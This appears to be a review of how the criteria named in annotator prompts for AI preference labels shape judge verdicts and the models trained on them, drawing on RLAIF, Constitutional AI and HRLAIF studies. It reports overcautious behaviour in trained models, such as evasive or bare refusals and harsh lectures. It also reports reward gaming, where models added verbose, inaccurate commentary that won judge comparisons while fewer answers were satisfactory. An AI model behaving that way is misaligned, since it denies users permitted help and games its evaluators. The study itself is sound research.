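# Naming criteria in prompts for AI preference labels: how words such as helpful, honest, harmless and concise shape which response is preferred

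## How a prompt with several criteria produces a preference label

A preference label records which of two responses to the same request an annotator preferred. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gather these labels in large numbers because it is often easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a rule for what makes an answer good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the responses. Developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response, and then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly.

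A language model can also do the comparing. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains on preference labels from a model, the AI annotator, which much of the literature calls a large language model (LLM) judge. AI annotators are attractive partly because they are cheaper. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06 and a human label about $0.67, at 2023 prices. Researchers also use AI annotators to rank finished models, which involves no training.

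An AI annotator with no special training for the job has only its instructions, called the annotator prompt, to indicate what the developer means by "better". The prompt usually names several criteria, such as helpfulness, honesty or conciseness, and may describe each one. The output is still a single choice, so the criteria have to be combined at some point.

### From a request to a label

In an invented example, a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. Response A says in two sentences to boil equal parts of water and white vinegar in the kettle, leave it for an hour, and rinse. Response B gives the same method in eight numbered steps and adds a paragraph on why limescale forms, an alternative with citric acid, and advice on how often to repeat the job. Both methods work.

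Lee and colleagues' procedure would turn this pair into a label by prompting a model to choose between the responses. The prompt opens with a preamble describing the task, optionally followed by a few worked examples. Then come the user's request, the two responses, numbered 1 and 2, and a stub such as "Preferred Response=" for the model to complete. The researchers read off the probabilities the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to add up to one (the softmax of the log-probabilities). If "1" has a probability of 0.24 and "2" a probability of 0.60, with the rest spread over other tokens, the probability that A, shown as response 1, is the better response is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.60), or 0.29.

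The result, 0.29 for A and 0.71 for B, is a soft label. A hard label would record only that the model preferred B, so a split of 0.49 to 0.51 would produce the same label. In a variant of the procedure, the model first writes out its reasons, and the researchers add these to the prompt before reading off the two probabilities. For summaries, their request for reasons names the criteria again, even where the preamble has already listed and described them.

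The model's choice can depend on which response comes first, an effect called position bias, so one pass is not enough. Lee and colleagues measured this bias in three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model family from 2023, by swapping the two candidates and counting how often the model chose the same position both times. The largest model did so on 18% of pairs and the smallest on 56%. The largest model tended to choose the first candidate, while the two smaller ones tended to choose the second. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

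*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter rule, under which a response wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any disagreement counts as a tie. The two rules can give different labels. Suppose the annotator gives A a probability of 0.52 when A comes first and 0.13 when A comes second. The average is about 0.33, so B wins under the averaging rule, but the stricter rule gives a tie because the annotator prefers A in one order and B in the other.

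In RLAIF the label now becomes training data. The reward model gives each response a number, r(A) and r(B), and treats the gap between them as a prediction:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability; zero becomes one half. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the cross-entropy between prediction and label, which for a soft label p is

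−[p · log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − p) · log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))]

For a single pair, this loss is smallest when the prediction equals p. With p = 0.29, the score gap is log(0.29 / 0.71), or −0.9, so the reward model learns to score the eight-step answer 0.9 points above the two-sentence one. The model is fitted to many thousands of pairs at once and will not match each exactly, but its scores will reflect a preference that recurs across the labels, and reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards that preference. To rank systems, the researcher skips the reward model and reinforcement learning and counts how often each system's responses win.

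### The parts of an annotator prompt

The default comparison prompt from Zheng and colleagues is a short example that names six criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The words "factors such as" introduce the list, so the judge may consider other criteria too. The prompt doesn't define any of the six or indicate whether their order matters. The judge must give a brief explanation, followed by a letter for A, B or a tie.

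The prompt also tells the judge to ignore the order of the responses, the assistants' names and the length of the answers. Ignoring length is difficult because the judge must also credit depth and level of detail, which usually take more words. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4 with this prompt gave the same verdict on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and an early Claude on 24%. All three judges are long out of date, and the test was hard because both answers in each pair came from the same model and were sometimes difficult even for people to tell apart. The results still show that telling a judge to avoid a bias doesn't necessarily remove it.

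Criterion descriptions define what each name means. For summaries, Lee and colleagues compared a "Base" preamble, which in effect asks only which summary is better, with a "Detailed" one that names coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality and describes each in a paragraph. The coherence description also ranks two qualities, with being understandable generally mattering more than being free of grammatical errors. The overall quality description allows the annotator to consider any other quality it finds important.

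The part of a prompt most easily left out is a rule for combining the criteria. The rule could give each criterion a numerical weight or rank the criteria by priority, for example by telling the annotator to choose the safer response, and the more helpful one only if both are equally safe. Neither of the two prompts above has such a rule. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgeProfile* that a rubric, a written list of criteria, leaves the judge to decide how much each criterion matters and what to do when they conflict. Detail and conciseness conflict in the kettle question, so a prompt that names both gives the annotator a reason to prefer each response but no rule for deciding which reason matters more.

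The output format limits which labels a judge can give. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes comparisons with two options, with a third option for a tie, and with four options, which separate ties between good responses from ties between bad ones. With only two options, a judge that rates the responses equally must still pick one, and its choice is recorded as a preference even if it was decided by something like the order in which the responses appeared.

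### Comparing or scoring, one verdict or several

An annotator can also score each response separately, for example from 1 to 10, and the response with the higher score is preferred. Scoring takes fewer calls when there are many responses. Ten responses to one request need ten calls to score, but comparing every pair takes 45, or 90 if each pair is judged in both orders. According to Zheng and colleagues, scores may not reflect small differences that a direct comparison would show, and they are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, model and human judgements also agree better on comparisons than on scores.

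An AI annotator's scores can serve directly as the reward, without a separate reward model. In what Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the annotator rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is based on the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability of each. For their dialogue task, a single scale covered two criteria, from 1 for a useless and dishonest response to 10 for a perfectly helpful and honest one. The scale doesn't make clear how to score a response that is helpful but dishonest.

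The other choice is between one overall verdict and a verdict on each criterion. A prompt can collect both in a single call, which is called joint judging. One template in the survey has the judge score accuracy, coherence, factuality and comprehensiveness from 1 to 3, then use those scores to give an overall score from 1 to 5. The judge writes each score with the earlier ones in its context, and the template leaves it to the judge how to combine the four scores into the overall one.

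In separate judging, a model scores each criterion in a separate call. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, had a model score responses on 13 criteria, including factuality, readability and being too long, with one prompt for each. They then fitted a weight for each criterion so that the weighted sum of the differences in score between two responses best predicted which one people had chosen. These weights determine how the criteria are combined, which the other prompts leave to the judge, and anyone can read and change them.

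### The verdict as a weighted sum

The same arithmetic can describe an annotator that gives only an overall verdict:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(b + Σ w_k d_k)

For each criterion k, d_k is +1 if response A has more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. The weight w_k is how far a difference on that criterion moves the verdict. A researcher collects many verdicts, records the d values for each pair, and finds the weights that best reproduce the verdicts. This is logistic regression. Cao and colleagues use it in this form for 21 AI judges, and a later section discusses the fitted weights. The same approach works on people. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features and fitted a weighted sum to the human choices. The weighted sum predicted 71.3% of choices not used in the fitting,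 about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

The term b is any pull towards A that remains when the criteria favour neither response. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) includes such a term for each judge. If A always comes first in the prompt, b includes position bias. For the kettle pair, the formula gives the split verdict described earlier, 0.52 in one order and 0.13 in the other, when the criteria add up to −0.9 and appearing first adds 1 in a response's favour.

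Verbosity bias is a preference for longer responses that isn't due to better content. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and putting a reworded copy of the list before the original, which made each answer longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias still varies between model families, so a correction tuned on one provider's models may not suit another's. In the formula, length is an unnamed criterion with its own weight. If the researcher leaves it out of the sum, the weight on detail will include some of its effect.

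Fitted weights describe the model's behaviour but do not show its internal computation, as Cao and colleagues say of their own weights. A judge may well weigh a criterion differently from one request to the next, or consider one criterion only when another is present.

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, fitted weighted sums to psychologists' judgements. He argued that even perfect prediction would not show that a formula matched the mental process, because formulas that look different can predict equally well. He also found that judges' accounts of how they reached their judgements could be unreliable. One counselling psychologist described an elaborate scheme in which some test scores mattered only in combination. A formula built to that description correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, and a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. An AI annotator's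 written explanation of its verdict may be unreliable in the same way.

*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found that, in 64 openly available judges, a small added classifier could recover the human preference from the judge's internal activations even where the judge's own verdict was wrong. It is not known whether the judges used that information.

### Three ways for a prompt to change the label

In the kettle example, B has more detail, so d(detail) = −1, and A is more concise, so d(conciseness) = +1. Suppose that b = 0 and that, when the prompt asks only for the better response, the annotator gives detail a weight of 1.2 and conciseness a weight of 0.3 (both weights are invented). The sum is −1.2 + 0.3 = −0.9, which gives P(A) = 0.29, so the label goes to B.

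Now the developer adds "concise" to the prompt, and the weight on conciseness rises to 1.5. The sum becomes −1.2 + 1.5 = 0.3, P(A) rises to 0.57, and the label flips to A, although neither response has changed. In a reward model that fitted this pair exactly, the two-sentence answer would move from 0.9 points behind to 0.3 points ahead.

Such a flip can also happen when the weights stay the same. The developer might instead have described detail as "the facts the user needs to do the job". Both responses contain those facts, so d(detail) changes from −1 to 0. Or suppose B includes a false aside that limescale is poisonous, which the annotator overlooked until the prompt named accuracy. Then d(accuracy) changes from 0 to +1, while the weight of accuracy remains 1.2.

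| What the developer adds to the prompt | What changes | Sum | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | −1.2 + 0.3 = −0.9 | 0.29 |
| The word "concise" | How much conciseness counts | −1.2 + 1.5 = 0.3 | 0.57 |
| A narrower description of detail | What the annotator takes "detail" to mean | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.57 |
| The word "accurate" | What the annotator notices | −1.2 + 0.3 + 1.2 = 0.3 | 0.57 |

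The numbers are chosen to make the three outcomes identical, so no one could tell them apart from the label alone. A researcher has to ask the annotator about each criterion separately. If the annotator's answer to "which response is more detailed?" is the same under both prompts but the overall verdict still changes, the weights are the more likely cause. Cao and colleagues distinguish perception, which response has more of a quality, from prioritization, how much the quality counts. Noticing and meaning both fall under perception, and separating them takes further tests, such as planting an error to see whether the annotator finds it, or using two descriptions under the same name. A real prompt may well affect noticing, meaning and weights at once.

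If the more detailed response in every pair is also the less concise one, d(detail) is always the opposite of d(conciseness), and the verdicts depend only on the difference between the two weights. Weights of 1.2 and 0.3 then fit exactly as well as 2.2 and 1.3, and a rise in the weight on conciseness looks the same as a fall in the weight on detail. To estimate the weights separately, a study needs pairs in which one response is both more detailed and more concise, such as a short response full of specifics and a long, repetitive one.

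## Prompts used in training pipelines and what the trained models learned

Published training pipelines show which criteria developers put in their annotator prompts and how the resulting models behaved, but they are weaker evidence of how the wording affected those models. Pipelines that name different criteria usually also differ in the data, the annotator, the model being trained and the training method, any of which could explain a difference between the trained models. Only a few papers include runs that differ in little besides the prompt.

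### What "helpful" already includes

Much of the vocabulary comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They proposed calling an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words because they are simple and memorable, but warned that the words are also ambiguous and that good behaviour involves a compromise between the three criteria.

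In their notes, a helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, as long as this isn't harmful, and does it as concisely and efficiently as possible. It also asks for missing details and suggests another approach when a request is ill-informed, such as one for help building a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information, expresses the right amount of uncertainty and doesn't overstate its abilities. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory content, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and is modest and careful when its advice could have serious consequences.

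These definitions overlap. Askell and colleagues treat brevity as part of helpfulness, so an annotator who shares their definition may count brevity twice when a prompt asks for a "helpful and concise" response. Modesty about consequential advice falls under harmlessness, but it is hard to separate from honestly expressing uncertainty.

The exception for harm matters more. If helpfulness excludes harmful tasks, an assistant that refuses to explain how to build a bomb is no less helpful, so helpfulness and harmlessness agree. Yet Askell and colleagues also expected the two to conflict when a user wants help with something harmful, which is true only if "helpful" has its everyday meaning, without the exception. If a prompt doesn't define "helpful", the annotator has to choose between the two meanings.

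In one pipeline, people comparing responses were typically asked for the most helpful and honest one, and a similar interface was used separately to look for harmful behaviour. Several later pipelines also treated honesty as part of helpfulness and judged harmlessness separately.

### One principle at a time

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. The AI annotator saw a conversation, two responses and one principle for choosing between them. The researchers had written 16 principles, all about harmlessness, and drew one at random for each comparison. Under one principle, the annotator had to decide which response was less harmful and choose the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. This wording describes harmlessness through four other qualities, and at least one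 of them, politeness, is compatible with dangerous advice.

The annotator applies one principle per comparison, so it never has to weigh all 16 at once, and the reward model later averages over the labels. Suppose that, for a certain kind of pair, 12 principles lead the annotator to give response A a probability of 0.9 and the other four lead it to give 0.3. Across many such pairs the labels average (12 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3) / 16 = 0.75, and the reward model learns to predict that value. An unusual principle therefore makes the reward model less confident but seldom reverses its preference. Bai and colleagues reported, as a qualitative observation, that 16 principles gave a more robust reward model than one. They did measure the effect in an earlier stage of training, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers under a randomly drawn principle. There the number of principles made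 no significant difference to how harmless the rewritten answers were.

The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness depended partly on the mixture of training data, because no prompt in the pipeline weighs one against the other. The researchers trained one reward model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. The balance probably also depended on the confidence of the labels. When the annotator wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the trained model learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers got better behaviour by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, without changing the principles.

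Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for both criteria, at a given level of helpfulness. It was also almost never evasive, engaging with sensitive questions and explaining its refusals. With too much training, however, the assistant became overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock phrases telling users that they were valued and cared for. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to steer the annotator away from over-reactive and accusatory responses. This seemed to help, but they did not report a measurement of the improvement.

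The same paper describes a similar case with human annotators. In earlier work, the company had asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasive answers, since "I can't answer that" harms no one. For the new evaluations, it told them to prefer the less evasive response when both were equally harmless. The measured difference in harmlessness between a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness was much smaller than in the earlier paper. The added instruction is a plausible cause, but the company had also changed its supplier of crowdworkers.

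### Helpfulness and harmlessness as separate tasks

Lee and colleagues trained separate models for helpful and harmless dialogue, so neither annotator prompt had to balance the two. Under the helpfulness prompt, the annotator discusses helpfulness and honesty before choosing the "most helpful and honest" response, but the prompt defines neither quality. Under the harmlessness prompt, the annotator picks the more harmful response, and the other one is preferred. This prompt doesn't define harm either, but it includes two worked examples, about embezzlement and ransomware, in which the more harmful response gives usable criminal advice.

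These prompts performed best among several. The researchers had compared short instructions with detailed ones by counting how often the AI label matched a human label. The figures below are for prompts without worked examples.

| Instructions | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Short, with reasons first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
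| Detailed, with reasons first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

Adding detail to the prompt improved results on summaries by 1.3 points without written reasons and 0.5 points with them. On helpfulness, it made no difference in one of these cases and lowered the result by 1.3 points in the other. On harmlessness, it helped in one case and hurt in the other. Each task had between 3,000 and 4,000 comparisons, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points and several of these differences could be due to chance.

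Lee and colleagues suggest that summaries are harder to judge and so benefit more from explanation. Alternatively, the detailed text may resemble the instructions that human raters usually receive. It could then raise agreement because the model and the raters are answering the same question, without making the model a better judge in general.

The models trained on AI labels did about as well as those trained on human labels at summarization and helpful dialogue, and better at harmless dialogue. Human evaluators preferred the AI-label model to the starting model for 71% of summaries and 63% of helpful dialogues, compared with 73% and 64% for the human-label model. For harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of the AI-label model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label model and 64% for the starting model.

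Part of the gain in summaries came from length. The AI-feedback summaries averaged 164 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model's. The researchers estimated that for summaries of equal length, the 71% would fall to 59%. The prompt lists coverage as a criterion, and longer summaries can cover more, so some of the extra length may have come from meeting the criteria. The correction doesn't separate useful length from padding. In helpful dialogue, the correction made little difference, lowering 63% to 61%.

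It is less clear whether the model improved on the qualities named in the prompt. In a small test on 70 examples, people ranked the two trained models' summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the rankings did not differ significantly between the models. When the researchers read the outputs, they noticed that the human-feedback model sometimes invented facts and the AI-feedback model sometimes wrote run-on sentences. The run-on sentences would fit the prompt, which describes coherence in a way that puts being understandable ahead of grammar, but a handful of examples can't establish the connection.

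*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the same two-way division with fuller descriptions. The annotator scored one response at a time from 1 to 10. The helpfulness prompt asks whether the response is a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help. It adds that a difficult personal situation may call for empathy, and a practical question for a concise response without irrelevant questions or comments. Honesty and brevity are both parts of helpfulness, as they nearly were for Askell and colleagues, but brevity counts only for some requests. The harmlessness prompt turns the 2021 definition into three questions about whether the response contains offensive content, helps with dangerous or illegal acts, or gives consequential advice without modesty or care.

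He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on scores from a 72-billion-parameter one, using four training methods. The helpfulness prompt's mention of brevity did little to determine response length. With the same prompt, responses averaged 185 characters under one method, 362 and 379 under two others, and 502 under the fourth. The paper's own method, which averaged 362 characters, had the highest win rate over a reference model, 93%. GPT-4-Turbo judged these comparisons, and no human evaluation checked them.

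On the harmlessness task, responses from models trained on AI feedback averaged 29 to 51 characters, compared with 115 for a model trained on human labels. A refusal such as "I can't help with that request." has 31 characters. Many of the responses may well have been bare refusals, because scoring only for harm does not reward an explanation or a safer alternative. Bai and colleagues had tried to train their assistant not to give bare refusals.

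He and colleagues also found that scoring responses one at a time agreed better with human labels than comparing them directly, for every annotator and task they tested. On harmlessness, GPT-4 agreed with human labels 79% of the time when scoring and 56% when comparing. This contradicts the survey by Gu and colleagues, which favoured comparisons. However, the test was somewhat unfair to comparisons because He and colleagues averaged the agreement rates from the two response orders instead of combining the two verdicts into one label, which left the full effect of position bias in the results.

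### One overall score for four criteria

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the technology company Tencent, documented a case in which AI labels made a model more popular and less reliable. With the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 rates two responses for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, none of which the prompt defines, and gives each response a single overall score from 1 to 10. The researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the scores.

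Li and colleagues then checked samples of 500 pairs from each main category of question against human judgements. Excluding ties, the AI labels matched the human judgements 78% of the time for open questions, 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 50%. They report that the annotator tended to reward detail and attractive style when it should have been checking whether answers were correct. The prompt names both accuracy and level of detail as criteria, but doesn't specify that a thorough explanation can't make up for a wrong answer.

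The annotator may have given too much weight to detail, or it may have missed the errors, since GPT-3.5 could not solve many of the problems itself. The pipeline doesn't separate these two causes. Missed errors should matter much less with current models, which solve such problems easily.

The hybrid method dealt with both. For multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 extracted the option each response had chosen, and the researchers compared it with the known answer. A correct response ranked above an incorrect one, regardless of style. If both were correct, the annotator compared their reasoning, and if both were wrong, the researchers left the pair out of training. For mathematics, the annotator received the correct answer in a single prompt, scored each final result against it, and deducted three points for errors in the working. Correctness took priority over everything else, and the annotator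 no longer had to find the answer. Its agreement with people rose to 82% for multiple-choice questions and 80% for mathematics. The method also added about 1,000 harmful requests, each with a harmful response and a safe rewrite.

Li and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model in each way, and an outside team judged the models' responses to 240 Chinese-language requests. The evaluators compared the responses with those of the starting model, and separately marked each one as satisfactory only if it was honest, harmless and effectively helpful.

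| Model | Satisfactory responses | Win ratio against starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | 50% |
| Basic AI labels | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Hybrid AI labels | 65.0% | 56.9% |

The model trained on basic labels won more comparisons but gave fewer satisfactory answers. The researchers attributed the wins mainly to style in answers that were already satisfactory. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting model gave the line, while the model trained on basic labels added a long commentary containing inaccurate statements. On a coding test that required only code, the same model surrounded its code with explanations, so the output could not run.

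The differences in satisfaction are small. Of 240 requests, the starting model answered 151 satisfactorily, the model trained on basic labels 140, and the hybrid model 156, a gain of five responses over the starting model. The evidence for a decline under basic labels is stronger. With longer training on those labels, the satisfactory share fell further, to 54.6%, and the average score on four standard benchmarks dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps, while the hybrid model stayed at 47.3.

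Better labels also didn't always improve the trained models' skills. In mathematics, 25% of answers were satisfactory for all three models, although the hybrid labels had been far more accurate there. For multiple-choice questions, the share rose from 60% to 75%, or three more responses out of 20.

### Separate scores and a fixed average

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used a model to score each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and labelled the response with the higher average as preferred. The method builds on UltraFeedback, a widely used public collection of AI preference data. The UltraFeedback procedure for selecting pairs uses a judge to score four responses to each request, then pairs the best with one of the other three at random.

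When the four scores are averaged, each point on a criterion adds a quarter of a point overall, and a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. A response with 3 for truthfulness, 5 for instruction following, 3 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness averages 4.0. It beats a response with 4, 3, 4 and 4, which averages 3.75, despite being less truthful and less honest. A false statement may well lower both truthfulness and honesty, in which case accuracy counts about twice. A developer who adds a criterion similar to an existing one therefore changes the weights in effect.

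Melikidze and colleagues also used criteria names when generating the responses, again following UltraFeedback. They gave each model a guiding principle picked at random from helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, to make the responses more varied. The names can therefore influence both the responses the judge chooses between and its choice.

Their main experiments kept the criteria fixed and varied which pairs of responses went into the training data. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset and averaged its scores on four benchmarks covering school mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general preference. The model averaged 0.506 before this training. Training on randomly chosen pairs raised the average by 0.046. Pairing the best of 30 responses with the worst raised it by 0.111, while another selection method raised it by only 0.016. The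 researchers treat differences of 0.008 or more as meaningful.

The largest gain, 0.137, came from data built without a judge or criteria, by always labelling the answer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as preferred over that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one. On the truthfulness benchmark, the resulting model gained 0.130, while the model trained on random pairs that a judge had explicitly scored for truthfulness and honesty gained 0.056. The judge-free data produced a much poorer reward model than the judged data and did worse with two other training methods. Still, the gain in truthfulness shows that a model can improve on a quality that no one named in the labelling, as long as the preferred responses tend to have more of it.

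### Runs that change the instructions

The pipelines differ in almost every component that could affect the trained model:

| Pipeline | Criteria for the AI annotator | How they combine | Annotator | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Harmlessness, under 16 principles | One random principle per pair; human labels for helpfulness added | Models of up to 52 billion parameters | Models of up to 52 billion parameters |
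| Lee and colleagues | Helpful and honest; harmful | One choice per task | PaLM 2 Large | PaLM 2 Extra-Small |
| Li and colleagues, basic version | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, detail | One overall score | GPT-3.5 | 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2 |
| He and colleagues | Helpful and honest, sometimes concise; harmful | One score per task | Qwen2, 72 billion parameters | Qwen2, 7 billion parameters |
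| Melikidze and colleagues | Truthfulness, instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | Average of four scores | A large language model | Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters |

If Li and colleagues' model became wordy and He and colleagues' did not, the fact that one prompt mentions concision and the other detail is only one of several possible explanations. Even the comparison within Li and colleagues' paper changes the criteria, the access to correct answers and some of the training data at the same time.

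Lee and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the prompt. They trained two summarisation models that differed only in the labelling prompt. The first prompt gave short instructions, while the second gave detailed instructions with four criteria and had the annotator write out its reasons before choosing. People preferred the second model's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after correction for length. This shows that the annotator's instructions can noticeably affect the trained model, even though the two sets of labels had matched human preferences at nearly the same rate (76.1% and 78.0%). It doesn't show how much the named criteria contributed, because the second prompt also added the written reasons.

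The reward models in this experiment ranked in the opposite order. The one trained on labels from the short prompt matched 77.9% of human preferences on pairs kept out of training, and the one trained on labels from the detailed prompt matched 74.2%. A developer who chose a prompt based on these results would have picked the one that led to worse summaries. Agreement with human labels is the usual measure of annotator prompts, but the prompt that scored higher on it differed between two stages of this pipeline.

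In another comparison, Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the annotator in two training runs. One run used its preference labels under the detailed prompt, and the other used its scores directly as the reward. The scoring prompt asked only for the quality of a summary from 1 to 10, without naming separate criteria. People preferred the summaries from the second run 60% of the time, or 56% after correction for length. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to skipping the reward model. If they are right, the benefit of skipping it outweighed any benefit from the four descriptions in the detailed prompt.

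Some recent work relies less on a fixed list of criteria. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 grades plans for alignment research under a simple, open-ended prompt, writing a detailed report before it gives a score. The written feedback goes to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which supplies the training rewards. For comparison, the researchers also gave Haiku the grading prompt written for Opus and trained directly on Haiku's scores. This comparison changes the annotator but not the instructions, so it doesn't test how the criteria affect the scores.

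Changing the criteria has its clearest effect on response length. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had an annotator compare two new responses from the model at every training step, and they updated the model directly on each judgment. Because there was no dataset to relabel or reward model to retrain, a new instruction to the annotator took effect immediately. When they told the annotator to prefer shorter responses, the trained model's responses became about two thirds shorter on average but were still better than the starting model's.

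Length is probably the easiest criterion for such a demonstration. An annotator can see which of two responses is shorter without knowing the subject, and the model can shorten its responses without learning anything new. Neither is true of accuracy, as GPT-3.5's labels for mathematics show. Guo and colleagues also explicitly told their annotator to prefer short responses, which is a stronger instruction than adding "concise" to a list of qualities.

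## Experiments that change which criteria are named

Showing an AI annotator the same two responses under different criteria tests the effect of the named criteria more directly than a training run does. If the annotator, the responses and the rest of the prompt stay the same, the criteria are the most likely cause of any change in which response the annotator prefers. It is hard to find pairs for which the right answer depends on the criterion, because a good response is often better than a poor one on almost every quality a prompt could name.

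A separate kind of experiment keeps a criterion's name but changes its definition. For example, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) varies the safety policy that a judge applies to a fixed response.

### Recovering criteria from labels

In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues wrote principles and used them to produce labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, started with the labels and searched for a short list of principles, a "constitution", that would lead an annotator to reproduce them. Their procedure has five steps:

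1. A model sees one pair of responses with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for many pairs, using two differently worded prompts.
2. A second model turns each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups similar principles.
3. The procedure picks one principle at random from each group, which removes most duplicates.
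4. For every pair, the model votes on which response each principle favours, or answers that the principle isn't relevant. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses a prompt of the same form.
5. The procedure drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or that hinder the reconstruction. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

An annotator model then labels pairs again with the surviving principles in its prompt. Its score is the share of original labels it reproduces. For comparison, the same model labels the pairs with a default prompt that asks for the better output without giving the principles.

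Ordinary preference data leaves little room for improvement, because the default annotator already agrees with most of the labels. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each labelled by four people, the constitutions roughly matched the default prompt. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every label, so that the "preferred" response was the one most people had rejected. They derived principles from 65 reversed pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o reproduced 27% of the reversed labels with the default prompt and 66% with the principles. In a larger run, with 324 pairs for each purpose, it reproduced 34% with the default prompt and 61% with the principles. The responses were the same under both prompts, so the principles must have changed the verdict on at least 39% of pairs in the smaller run and 27% in the larger one.

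The reversal was incomplete, since inverting each of the default annotator's answers would have scored 73% in the smaller run. Some of the shortfall may come from condensing many choices into a few principles, and some from the annotator's own preferences. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same principles written by GPT-4o, did no better than chance on the reversed labels, probably largely because of its own preferences. Claude models used one of these constitutions more successfully, but less well than GPT-4o.

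The content of the principles also mattered, since annotators no longer beat chance on reversed data when Findeis and colleagues skipped the testing and filtering steps. But skipping the removal of duplicates improved the results on reversed AlpacaEval labels. They suggest that repeating a principle reinforces it when the model is strongly biased against it.

Naming criteria also helped when the labels did not conflict with the annotator's usual preferences. In one test with invented data, the labels favoured cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream, and the recovered principles again raised agreement with the labels. In another, the researchers derived constitutions for two groups of people whose preferences differed from the average. One group's principles favoured concise responses, while the other's often favoured more detailed descriptions. Each constitution reproduced its own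 group's labels better than the default prompt did, but did not transfer well to the other group's. These samples had only 30 and 80 pairs, and the researchers tested the principles on the same pairs they had derived them from.

A principle that reproduces people's choices may not be the reason for them. Some constitutions for the original AlpacaEval labels included a rule to prefer verbose or redundant responses, which few people would consciously follow. Findeis and colleagues warn that quite different constitutions can fit the same labels equally well. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about how annotators respond to principles than about why people made their choices.

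### A case for each response

Reversing a whole dataset may teach the annotator to prefer worse answers. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, avoided this problem by using pairs where either response could reasonably win. They took 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, and kept to creative and everyday requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy. When two other people checked 50 of the pairs, they judged both responses acceptable in over 92% of them.

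GPT-4o read each request and its two responses, then wrote one set of criteria that would favour the first response and another that would favour the second. The criteria had to be general, without details from the responses. Each pair became two test questions with opposite answers. In one, the criteria favoured the response the LMArena user had chosen, and in the other, the response that user had rejected. The rejection was one person's vote, and a majority might not have agreed with it.

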